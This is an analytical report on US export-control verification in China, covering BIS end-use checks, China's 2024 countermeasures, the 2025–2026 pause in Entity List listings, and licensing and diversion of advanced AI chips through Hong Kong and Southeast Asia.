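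They also counted verifications by the year BIS approved them, not the year an officer made the visit. For example, a check on a factory in Wuhan that BIS approved in 2021 but carried out in 2023, after China began cooperating, would appear in the table under 2021.

Finally, the table leaves out pre-license checks, so it cannot be used to confirm the officials' totals. The omission does not explain the 230 verifications.

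| Figure | Period | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 a year | 2016–2021 | Checks that officers conducted | China |
| Over 130 | Fiscal year 2023 | Checks that officers completed, with no breakdown by type | China |
| 238 | Fiscal year 2023 | Post-shipment verifications that BIS approved | China and Hong Kong |

The audit is therefore consistent with the officials' claim but doesn't prove it. To settle the matter, BIS would have to publish the dates of its visits to the mainland.

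The rise from 62 verifications in 2022 to 238 in 2023 is also hard to interpret. BIS may have approved few mainland checks while it expected China to refuse them, and many more once MOFCOM started to cooperate. Much of the increase could instead have been in Hong Kong, where American officials were looking for goods that companies were sending on to Russia. The auditors did not explain why the number then fell by 27 percent in 2024.

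### What 60 visits can detect

Sixty visits a year can detect a widespread problem even in a country that receives around two million American exports, because the chance of detection depends mainly on the size of the sample, not its share of the total.

Suppose Chinese buyers have 20,000 controlled machines and 5 percent of them, or 1,000, are missing. BIS chooses 60 machines at random and sends an officer to look for each one. (These numbers are invented.) Each machine has a 95 percent chance of being where it should be, so the chance that at least one of the 60 is missing is

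1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

So BIS would have about a 95 percent chance of noticing the problem, and almost the same chance if there were two million machines.

Now suppose BIS has to announce the visits, and half the time the warning lets the buyers hide every gap, perhaps by borrowing similar machines. The chance of noticing falls from 95 percent to about 48 percent. BIS would then be slightly more likely than not to see 60 clean results even though 1,000 machines were missing.

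That calculation assumes the buyers either all succeed or all fail, as they might if a ministry coordinated them. If each buyer acted alone and had an even chance of hiding its own gap, BIS would still notice a gap 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.975^60), because one buyer's failure would be enough. Advance notice therefore does much more harm if the government that arranges the visits also helps hide the diversion. There is no public evidence that MOFCOM does this.

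A government that wanted to protect diverters could do so just by refusing a few visits. On average, only three of the 60 machines would be missing. If the ministry knew which three, it could refuse those visits and allow the other 57, and every check BIS completed would have a favorable result. A count of successful checks means little unless BIS also reports how many requests the government refused or delayed.

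Even if companies got no advance notice and refused no visits, 60 visits would probably miss rare diversion. If one machine in 1,000 were missing, the chance of detecting it would be about 6 percent, and BIS would need roughly 3,000 visits to raise that to 95 percent. A sample can also show that machines are missing without locating most of them. In the first example, officers would discover about three of the 1,000 missing machines.

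BIS targets its checks at risky buyers and goods, so it should find more violations per visit than it would by checking at random. But that depends on choosing well, and auditors of the export controls on Russia found that BIS did not reliably do so. Because the checks are targeted, BIS also cannot use the results to estimate how common diversion is among Chinese buyers in general.

If BIS checks 1.4 percent of licenses, a buyer thinking of diverting a machine has only about a 1 in 70 chance of a visit, unless something makes that buyer look suspicious.

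### What a clean visit proves

A favorable result from a scheduled visit is good evidence that the company exists at the address it gave and that someone there can account for the goods. If the officer compares serial numbers, it is also good evidence that the right machine was there that day. A scheduled visit is enough to expose many front companies, which may have no factory to show even with advance notice.

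A check provides weaker evidence of what happened before and after the visit. A company with several weeks' notice could retrieve a portable instrument it had lent to a military laboratory, then send it back to the laboratory once the officer had left. It would have much more trouble moving a hydraulic press. If a company says it has used up a chemical or a set of filters, there is nothing to inspect, and the officer has to rely on the company's records and explanations.

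How much BIS should learn from a clean visit depends on how easily a guilty buyer could have passed. Suppose BIS thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a buyer has diverted a machine. An honest buyer always passes, and a guilty one with advance notice passes half the time. Out of 100 such buyers, 80 honest ones and 10 guilty ones would pass, so the chance that a buyer who passes is guilty is 10 in 90, or about 11 percent.

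A clean visit would reduce the chance that the buyer is guilty from 20 percent to zero if guilty buyers could never pass. If they could always pass, the chance would stay at 20 percent and BIS would learn nothing from the visit.

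## China's countermeasures and the pause in US listings, 2024–2026

On December 1, 2024, new regulations gave China its own list of foreign buyers it could not verify. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can now restrict exports to foreign companies that do not cooperate with its checks on how they use Chinese goods. Over the next two years, the ministry also put dozens of American companies on harsher lists, while the United States almost stopped adding companies to its own lists.

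### Permission to receive an officer

China's cabinet issued the Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items in October 2024. The regulations require a Chinese company that receives a foreign government's request for a visit or on-site check related to export controls to report it to MOFCOM immediately. The company may not accept the request, or promise to accept it, without the ministry's consent. MOFCOM had announced a similar ban in 2007, during the dispute over the Validated End-User program.

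BIS requires buyers on the Unverified List to sign a statement promising to cooperate with end-use checks, which conflicts with China's ban on such promises. A Chinese buyer that signs without asking MOFCOM may be breaking Chinese law. If it refuses to sign, its American supplier cannot ship.

Chinese law also limits what a company can tell a US officer during an end-use check. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The Export Control Law of 2020 prohibits organizations from sending information about export controls abroad if it could endanger national security. A cautious company might therefore withhold production records even during a visit MOFCOM had arranged. That would matter most for goods the buyer has used up, because the officer can't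 inspect them.

### China's watch list

China's 2024 regulations provide for a watch list of uncooperative foreign buyers that closely resembles the US Unverified List. MOFCOM may list an importer or end user that fails to cooperate with verification or supply documents by the deadline, if the ministry then cannot confirm who is using the goods or for what.

| | China's watch list | US Unverified List |
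|---|---|---|
| Reason for listing | The buyer did not cooperate or provide documents in time, so MOFCOM could not verify the end user or end use | BIS could not complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control |
| Easier routes that the exporter loses | General licenses, and export certificates obtained by registering a sale | License exceptions |
| What the exporter must do instead | Apply for a license for the individual sale, with a risk assessment of the buyer and a promise to obey the rules | Apply for a license if the goods would have needed an exception |
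| Goods that need no license | No special requirement | The buyer must sign a statement |
| Time limit for reviewing a license | The usual limit of 45 working days does not apply | The listing sets no special limit, but BIS may wait for a pre-license check |
| How a buyer gets off | It cooperates and MOFCOM finds no misuse; MOFCOM may then remove it | BIS verifies the buyer and must then remove it |
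| Harsher list | Export control list | Entity List |

The main difference is that the US rules distinguish a company's refusal from its government's. BIS treats a company's own refusal as a reason for the Entity List, not the Unverified List. China's watch list is for buyers that do not cooperate, and the regulations do not separately mention their governments. An American company that ignored MOFCOM's questions because the US government told it to would still have failed to cooperate, so China could list it for its government's decision, just as BIS can list a Chinese company whose visit MOFCOM blocks.

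China also has not published a timetable for moving a company from the watch list to the harsher export control list. MOFCOM can add buyers to the export control list if they break their end-use commitments or might endanger China's security.

By creating the watch list, China accepted that an exporting country may ask foreign buyers to account for its goods. It can still object to the US practice of sending officials to inspect buyers in person, because MOFCOM can verify a buyer from documents alone.

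### Chinese lists as retaliation

MOFCOM soon put American companies on the export control list, though not for failing to answer questions. On January 2, 2025, a month after the regulations took effect, it listed 28, many of them arms makers. In April, after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, it listed 16 more. It also put 11 companies on a separate "unreliable entity list," which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there.

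China has since suspended both sets of April measures as part of a trade truce. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), exporters still have to apply to MOFCOM before sending dual-use items to the 16 companies, and the ministry grants licenses to those that meet its requirements.

In June 2026, the US government added Alibaba, BYD and other large Chinese companies to its list of Chinese military companies (Frontado, 2026, *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*). That list is separate from the Entity List and does not itself restrict exports. Two weeks later, MOFCOM put 10 American companies on its export control list. They included drone makers, the military truck maker Oshkosh Defense, and two companies working to build an American supply of rare earths, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A ministry spokesperson said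 the move was a response to the American list (Global Times, 2026, *China adds 10 US entities to export control list*).

According to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026), the June restrictions bar anyone in any country from supplying the 10 companies with dual-use items of Chinese origin. The EAR has long applied to American goods abroad in much the same way.

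When the US lists a Chinese company, MOFCOM can now do much more in response than delay an end-use check. It is also hiring people to run its export controls. Reuters' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs* (2026) found 45 openings at the ministry that could involve export controls in that year's civil service recruitment, compared with 11 in both 2022 and 2023.

### The last change to the Unverified List

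BIS does not appear to have changed the Unverified List since April 25, 2025. That day, it added 18 parties and removed five, according to *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025). Five of the additions were in China, six in Finland, three in Turkey, two in Kazakhstan, and one each in Italy and the United Kingdom.

BIS said only that it could not verify the 18 companies through an end-use check. Finland is not known to have obstructed American officers, so the Finnish listings probably involved companies that officers could not find or goods that the companies could not account for. The five Chinese listings could have had the same causes, so they are not good evidence that MOFCOM had started refusing visits again.

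Three of the five entities removed were Chinese. BIS had verified two of them, Bada Group Hong Kong and PNC Systems (Jiangsu), according to PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List*. The third, Small Leopard Electronics, was removed because it had been on the Entity List since October 2024. Its move to the Entity List, like YMTC's, does not establish that the United States carried out its threat over a blocked check.

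### Twenty thousand more companies

In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed parties held at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Before this "affiliates rule," the restrictions had applied only to the companies and addresses on the list, so a listed company could keep buying American goods through a subsidiary with a different name.

The rule added up the holdings of different listed owners. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a battery maker and another owned 25 percent, the battery maker would face the same restrictions, even though neither owner had a majority.

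*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 more companies in China alone. According to Miller & Chevalier, the rule also applied to companies owned by parties on two other US lists, but not to those owned by parties on the Unverified List.

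The rule made the second step of the two-step policy more severe. If a blocked check put a manufacturer on the Entity List, its majority-owned subsidiaries would also lose their American supplies, which would have given MOFCOM more reason to allow the check.

The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. On October 9, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month. The United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its October controls, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). BIS also removed one Chinese organization from the Entity List, effective November 10, the day the suspension began.

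The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, in a rule signed by Kessler (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). BIS has not withdrawn the affiliates rule, which will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again.

China also extended its suspensions by two months, including those covering two groups of 16 and 11 American companies it had listed in April 2025. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reported that the two governments had held a video call on trade the previous Friday. BIS had filed its extension the day before the call, so the two sides had probably agreed on at least part of the exchange in advance.

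### A year with no new Chinese entries

After the truce, BIS also stopped adding to the Entity List. Koren and Spicher found no additions between October 2025 and June 26, 2026, the longest gap since 2008. By their count, BIS had made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, it would have made about seven rounds of additions during the gap.

| Period | Additions to the Entity List, all countries |
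|---|---|
| March 2025 | 82 |
| September 2025 | 32 |
| October 2025 | 29 |
| November 2025 to late June 2026 | 0 |
| November 2026 | 7 |

The 2025 figures, from Miller & Chevalier, show that the second Trump administration kept listing companies until just before the truce, though less often than its predecessor. Reuters counted 131 China-related additions in 2025, about half the pace of 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a worldwide total of 143 for these three months, unless Reuters also counted the companies the Biden administration listed in January.

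Koren and Spicher wrote that Commerce paused export control actions affecting China after the Busan meeting. That pause is probably the main reason for the gap in listings, but it does not fully explain why BIS also listed nobody in other countries. Miller & Chevalier cited staff turnover and a long government shutdown as reasons for the bureau's low activity overall.

The pause in listings made the list less useful because companies can change their names. BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, then amended the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company renamed itself. When BIS stops updating the list, exporters who screen customers against it will miss later name changes.

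BIS resumed listings on November 23, 2026, when it announced the addition of seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. These may have been its first additions in more than a year, and none of the companies was in China. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and denied diverting restricted chips (Liang 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

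BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies would be involved in diverting advanced chips. Its agents had already checked Megaspeed on site with Singaporean police in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). MOFCOM could therefore infer little from this case about what BIS would do to a company in Wuhan whose government had refused a visit.

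### What Congress has learned about delays

Peters told a House hearing in February 2026 that he had not yet seen evidence of long delays in China, but he agreed that delays of a year would not be reasonable, New Kerala reported.

Peters's answer is consistent with delays long enough to breach the two-step policy. House staff had found that a visit could take 100 days to arrange. Peters might not call that a long delay, but it would run 40 days past the policy's first deadline.

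Peters (2026) said in a written statement that the enforcement staff's resources were "spread thin" and that more money would bring "better accountability of licensed trade abroad." The statement does not mention end-use checks, the Unverified List or access to Chinese companies, so it does not show how many visits BIS had requested in China or how long MOFCOM had taken to answer.

The new reporting law, which Trump signed in August 2025, should give Congress some of this information. It required Commerce to send its first annual report within a year, but Commerce does not have to publish the reports. The law covers trade with companies on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, another BIS list of restricted buyers. A Chinese company facing its first 60-day deadline is usually on neither, so the reports could leave out many of the cases that would show whether MOFCOM is meeting the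 deadlines.

In June 2026, Baird, a Republican congressman from Indiana, proposed a broader review of several questions about China and export controls, including how reliable end-use checks on Chinese companies are (Baird 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The State Department would have led the review, rather than the bureau that conducts the checks.

### Is BIS still applying the two-step policy?

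BIS has not announced an end to the policy, and in 2026 the Commerce inspector general still described a procedure that gives host governments 60 days to arrange a visit. It is less clear whether anything happens when a government misses the deadline.

MOFCOM may have arranged every visit on time since April 2025, in which case BIS would have had no reason to list a Chinese company over a blocked check. Peters's answer is consistent with this.

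But it would not explain why the Unverified List seems not to have changed for any country. If about a quarter of BIS's checks worldwide still end in an unfavorable or unverified rating, there are roughly 350 such results a year. Many would not justify a listing, but it is very unlikely that none did in 19 months. BIS also appears to have removed no parties, even though it must remove any listed party it verifies.

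BIS has probably stopped most of its work on maintaining the list. The truce may have made officials reluctant to add Chinese companies, while turnover and the shutdown slowed work on all countries. Whatever the cause, a Chinese company that missed its deadline in 2026 had little reason to expect a listing, so the two-step policy seems to survive only as a procedure for requesting visits.

### Why China might still allow visits

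A threat that BIS rarely carries out should matter less to MOFCOM. In the earlier laser maker example, a visit was worth allowing only if the chance of a listing was above 10 percent. A ministry that put the chance at 30 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in 2026 would allow the visit in 2023 and refuse it in 2026, even if nothing about the company or the visit had changed.

Peters gave his answer four months after the truce and ten months after the last additions to the Unverified List, so it is some evidence that China has not become less cooperative. But the evidence is weak because BIS has not published a count of visits in China for that period.

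MOFCOM may be allowing visits because it thinks the pause is temporary. The latest suspensions last only two months, and BIS could use a visit refused during the truce as grounds for listing a company afterwards. The ministry may also want to protect the truce, since a dispute over inspections would give American critics of the deal an argument against it.

If the visits depend on the truce, its collapse would give MOFCOM one less reason to admit officers, and BIS could lose access just as Washington became more suspicious of Chinese buyers. In 2022, the threat of listings seems to have led MOFCOM to admit more officers even as new chip controls strained relations. After a collapse, BIS would have to make the threat of listings believable again, which might mean putting companies on the Entity List because their government had refused a visit.

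### The case for restraint

Washington had good reason to avoid new listings during the talks. China's curbs on rare earths threatened supplies for American carmakers, energy companies and arms manufacturers, and China had tightened them within two weeks of the affiliates rule. A scheduled visit to a university laboratory usually yields only modest evidence about one buyer, so few officials would risk a magnet shortage by listing a buyer over a late visit.

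Chinese experts whom Ma interviewed also said that the November 2026 extensions would reassure businesses and create room for further negotiations, and they urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. Ma's newspaper, Global Times, is state-run, but American exporters also benefit when they can plan sales without expecting a customer to be listed soon.

By holding back, the United States also shows China that retaliation works. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the American retreat was "a direct acknowledgement of China's growing leverage." Lawmakers from both parties criticized the administration for approving chip sales to China. If MOFCOM concludes that leverage over rare earths can keep Chinese companies off the Entity List, it will have less reason to let inspectors in, regardless of the published deadlines.

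The truce has also survived more US listings than one would expect from this argument for restraint. In June 2026, China responded to the expanded military-company list by restricting 10 companies, but both governments still extended their main concessions in November. On November 24, the day after BIS announced the listing of Alibaba's subsidiary, MOFCOM extended another suspension, of part of its controls on dual-use exports to the United States, until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). MOFCOM had probably decided on this extension before the listing was announced, but it did not reverse the decision afterward.

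The risk to the trade talks was therefore a strong reason to suspend a rule that affected 20,000 Chinese companies, but a much weaker reason to leave the Unverified List unchanged, because adding a few companies to that list would not stop them from buying American goods. BIS could start with removals, which Beijing would welcome. If any Chinese companies have passed a check since April 2025, removing them from the list would show MOFCOM that companies can still benefit from a check.

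## AI chip licenses and diversion through third countries, 2022–2026

BIS listed the seven Southeast Asian companies in November 2026 over advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Despite the American controls of October 2022, Chinese companies can still get computing power by buying chips under an American license, buying smuggled chips, or renting chips in another country. End-use checks in China work best for the licensed chips, because an officer in Beijing has no address to check for smuggled chips, and the rented ones are outside China.

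### Harder to check than a hydraulic press

The press at Nanchang was still there after the other machines had been moved. AI chips are easier to move than the press. One person can carry a card containing an H200, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Data centers usually run these chips in servers of eight, but an owner can take a server apart and sell the chips separately.

There are also far more AI chips to check than there were fast computers. Commerce verified only one of the 191 fast computers that exporters reported sending to China in the first year of mandatory checks. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland. At eight chips per server, that is enough for 75,000 servers.

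Chips also change hands more often. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server makers such as Dell, but many buy from small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them, although they are not allowed to deliberately avoid finding out. A foreign reseller that diverts chips breaks American law, but BIS may need the reseller's records and a visit to prove it, and both may depend on another government's help.

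An officer could not tell from BIS's own records how many chips to expect, because license applications and export filings show how many a company has received over time but not how many it still has. BIS requires inventory logs from data centers in a special version of the Validated End-User program, but its ordinary record-keeping rules do not require them. Even without an inventory, an officer might notice that a building is much too small for the chips supposed to be in it.

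A 2026 indictment of people linked to the server maker Super Micro alleges that inspectors saw replica servers instead of real ones. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering. Doing so takes more skill than reading serial numbers, and BIS has rarely sent engineers on its checks, though it did for the chipmaking tool in 2003.

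Chips are easier to check than machine tools in that an officer can examine hundreds in one visit to a data center, which may hold thousands. But 500 chips are enough to make a powerful computer, even if they are a tiny share of a large order. If 500 of a buyer's 100,000 chips were missing, an officer who tried to locate 60 chosen at random would have about a 26 percent chance of discovering that any were gone.

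The biggest difference between chips and machine tools is that people in another country can use a chip over a network. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, and an officer who visited the data center would still find every chip in place. Someone watching the CATIC machines could have seen what parts they were making, but a server looks the same whatever it is computing and whoever is using it.

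### The January 2026 license conditions

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licenses to send chips as powerful as the H200 to China. In 2025, after trade negotiations with Beijing, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. On January 15, 2026, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register that replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau.

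The rule sets two limits on a chip's performance. Its total processing performance (TPP), which measures computing speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic, must be below 21,000. The rate at which it exchanges data with its memory must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below both limits. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, still face a presumption of denial.

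The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use manufacturing capacity that those customers need. The combined TPP of the chips it sends to China and Macau also may not exceed half that of the same chips it has shipped for use in the United States. For example, if Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

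Before every shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States to confirm that they are no more powerful than the license allows. The laboratory chooses the sample and may not have a financial stake in the buyer or the seller.

Other conditions require the Chinese buyer to screen its customers so that military users and companies on the Entity List cannot use the chips, even remotely. The exporter sends BIS a description of the screening and of the buyer's physical security. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, BIS also asks for a list of remote users who are in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or who belong to companies based there. Such a buyer needs BIS's approval to share model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, with users not named in the application.

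The rule does not require the buyer to admit inspectors after delivery. BIS wrote only that it would "routinely confirm" parts of the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate." It can still request an end-use check, as it can for any export it licenses, and it could make access a condition of a particular license. Licenses are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has set such a condition. In either case, a US officer would need MOFCOM's consent to inspect, which a Chinese buyer cannot promise.

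| Condition | Where the evidence is | Can BIS check it without Chinese consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are within the performance limits | An American laboratory | Yes |
| American customers do not have to wait for chips | The exporter's orders and production plans | Yes |
| China and Macau receive no more than half the American total | The exporter's sales records and export filings | Yes |
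| The buyer is not a military user or on the Entity List | Government lists, public records and intelligence, but also the buyer's premises | Partly |
| The buyer screens its customers, including remote ones | A written description in the application, and user records in China | Only the description |
| The buyer keeps the chips secure | A written description in the application, and the site in China | Only the description |
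| The buyer does not pass model weights to unapproved users | The buyer's computers | No |

BIS can therefore enforce the conditions that protect American supply much more easily than those meant to keep chips from the Chinese military. Even a buyer willing to hand over its user records might need official approval under China's Data Security Law.

The laboratory tests could still help with later visits. Every licensed chip has to pass through the United States, so BIS could record all the serial numbers before export for an officer to compare with the chips in a Chinese data center, though the rule does not require this.

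BIS expected the rule to add only about 100 license applications a year. If BIS approved them all and MOFCOM allowed the visits, two officers in Beijing could check every buyer at the pace BIS reached in fiscal year 2023, though each visit would take longer if the officers tested servers.

### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

Few of the chips have reached mainland China. In July 2026 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He was counting both the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

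By May the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so American licensing was not the main obstacle to deliveries. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 H200s but had received only about 10,000 each by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, AsiaOne reported, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands on the mainland.

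Beijing was holding back the rest to protect sales of domestic chips. It approves imports case by case and wanted most of the chips that companies could buy to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models but should give priority to Chinese processors for running the models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

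The two governments' rules probably explain why so many chips ended up in Hong Kong. BIS offers case-by-case review only for users in China and Macau. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS still presumes it will deny a license if a Chinese-owned company wants the chips elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Hong Kong suits both governments because US export controls treat it as part of China, but it is outside the mainland's customs border.

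The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people. If both that figure and Kessler's testimony are right, nearly all the chips in Hong Kong arrived in less than four months. If all the chips were exported under the January rule, Nvidia must also have shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers to stay under the cap.

Chips in Hong Kong warehouses should be easier to count than chips in data centers across the mainland. BIS has an officer in the city. In 2004, Hong Kong did not ask for advance notice of checks, though its government may be less accommodating now. BIS has not announced any check on the stockpile.

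Chinese buyers have turned to the unofficial market. One person told Reuters that a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s in late October, about three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan.

Some purchases involve only a few cards. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, named a supplier for two H200 cards in October, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The university's notice did not confirm delivery or say where the cards came from. BIS would have little chance of finding two cards through scheduled visits to licensed buyers.

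### What a Chinese data center could lose

MOFCOM would again have to weigh the expected loss from a listing against the harm from a visit. That harm is probably greater for an AI data center than for a laser factory, because an officer who asked for user records might learn which models the company was training and for whom. If the armed forces were among its customers, refusing the visit would keep that hidden.

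A listing does less harm to a buyer that already has its chips. The United States cannot take them back, and they seldom break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year. It could keep working for years after a listing, though its chips would gradually become outdated.

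Suppose, using invented numbers, that MOFCOM counts a listing as a loss of 100 if the company is still waiting for its chips, but only 20 once it has them. Allowing a visit is a loss of 10, and refusing one carries a 30 percent chance of a listing. Before delivery, the expected loss from refusing would be 30, so MOFCOM would allow the visit. After delivery, it would be only 6, so MOFCOM would refuse.

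BIS would therefore have more influence if it allowed chips to be shipped in batches and inspected each batch before allowing the next. Beijing's import limits have unintentionally split shipments in a similar way. ByteDance and Tencent each have about 10,000 chips and US permission for up to 90,000 more, so BIS could require an inspection of each company's first 10,000 before allowing further shipments.

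But a threat to withhold chips means little to a government that already limits their import. Those limits are strong evidence that Beijing values additional H200s much less than Chinese companies do. The companies might lobby for a visit, as they did in 2022, but officials who want to build up China's own chip industry may see some benefit in losing an American supplier's sale. James wrote that Chinese chips had already cornered the domestic market.

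The H200 still has capabilities that Chinese chips lack, which helps to explain the high prices on the unofficial market. Adding a company to the Entity List would also cut it off from much more than the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. A listed company would need a license to receive any of them.

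An order that large also makes a listing less likely, because Nvidia would lose the sale and the US government would lose money. Trump plans to take 25 percent of the revenue from sales to China. He has linked that plan to a 25 percent tariff he imposed on imports of chips in the H200's class, with exemptions for many domestic uses.

MOFCOM might still agree to a few scheduled visits, because it would give up little if the officer only counted servers. It has much less reason to allow a visit that would show who was using the servers.

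### Licenses for five more countries

BIS does not need MOFCOM's consent to check chips in Southeast Asia, but until recently it had fewer opportunities to check them before they were shipped. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. A company in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could then generally buy the chips without a license.

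The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule of November 19, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." It took effect before the public could comment. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order on terminology.

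A license requirement allows BIS to visit a data center in Malaysia before any chips leave the United States and to withhold the license if the visit does not take place, so it does not have to punish anyone afterward. But BIS may struggle to make enough visits, since it has one officer in Singapore and none in Latin America.

Megaspeed's case suggests that on-site access alone does not ensure prompt enforcement. The Singapore company made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to reports cited in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after its agents had checked the company on site. BIS may have needed that time to gather evidence, or the pause in listings may have delayed the addition.

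### Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies

The November rule also restricts what a data center outside China can rent to Chinese companies. BIS had long held that using a computer remotely did not by itself count as an export. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

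BIS set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip just under the January rule's limit has a TPP of nearly 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold. It would take somewhat more H200s, because each has a lower TPP.

The rule treats data centers that work together over a network as one. A Chinese company could apparently avoid the rule by renting 500 chips from each of several unconnected data centers. But it would have trouble using them all to train one large model, because connecting the sites could bring them under the rule.

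The license requirement also applies if a data center starts renting to Chinese companies after receiving the chips, even if its current owner did not buy them from the original exporter. Data centers that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online stores use to suggest products.

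To enforce these limits, BIS needs to know who is using the chips. The data center's contracts and usage records should show this. They are outside China, so the host government can help BIS obtain them. But the records may list only a local company. If a Chinese parent has hidden its ownership, the proof may be in corporate records that only Chinese authorities can provide.

China objected before the rule took effect. Its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM still extended one of its own suspensions a week later, so its threat had not yet disrupted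 the truce.

### Punishing a country instead of a company

While the two-step policy threatens individual companies, the November rule threatens a whole country if its government lets companies evade the chip controls.

| | Two-step policy | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a penalty | A government fails to arrange a check | Commerce decides that a country tolerates evasion of the rule |
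| Who may suffer | The company that BIS wanted to visit | Chip buyers and exporters throughout the country, as well as those involved in the evasion |
| Possible penalties | The Unverified List, then the Entity List | Import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status under US export controls for the country; the Entity List or temporary export bans for those involved |
| Deadlines | 60 days for each step | BIS announced none |

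The country-level threat puts pressure on the government that decides whether to cooperate. Suppose a government would lose 5 if BIS listed one local data center, while allowing a visit would cost it 10. It would refuse even if the listing were certain. If it could instead lose 200 because its whole data center industry might go without American chips, it should allow the visit as long as it thought the chance of that penalty was above 5 percent. (These numbers are also invented.)

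The larger penalty would also harm more innocent companies. An honest data center in Thailand could lose its supply of chips because of a smuggler it had never dealt with, and arranging a successful end-use check of its own might not help.

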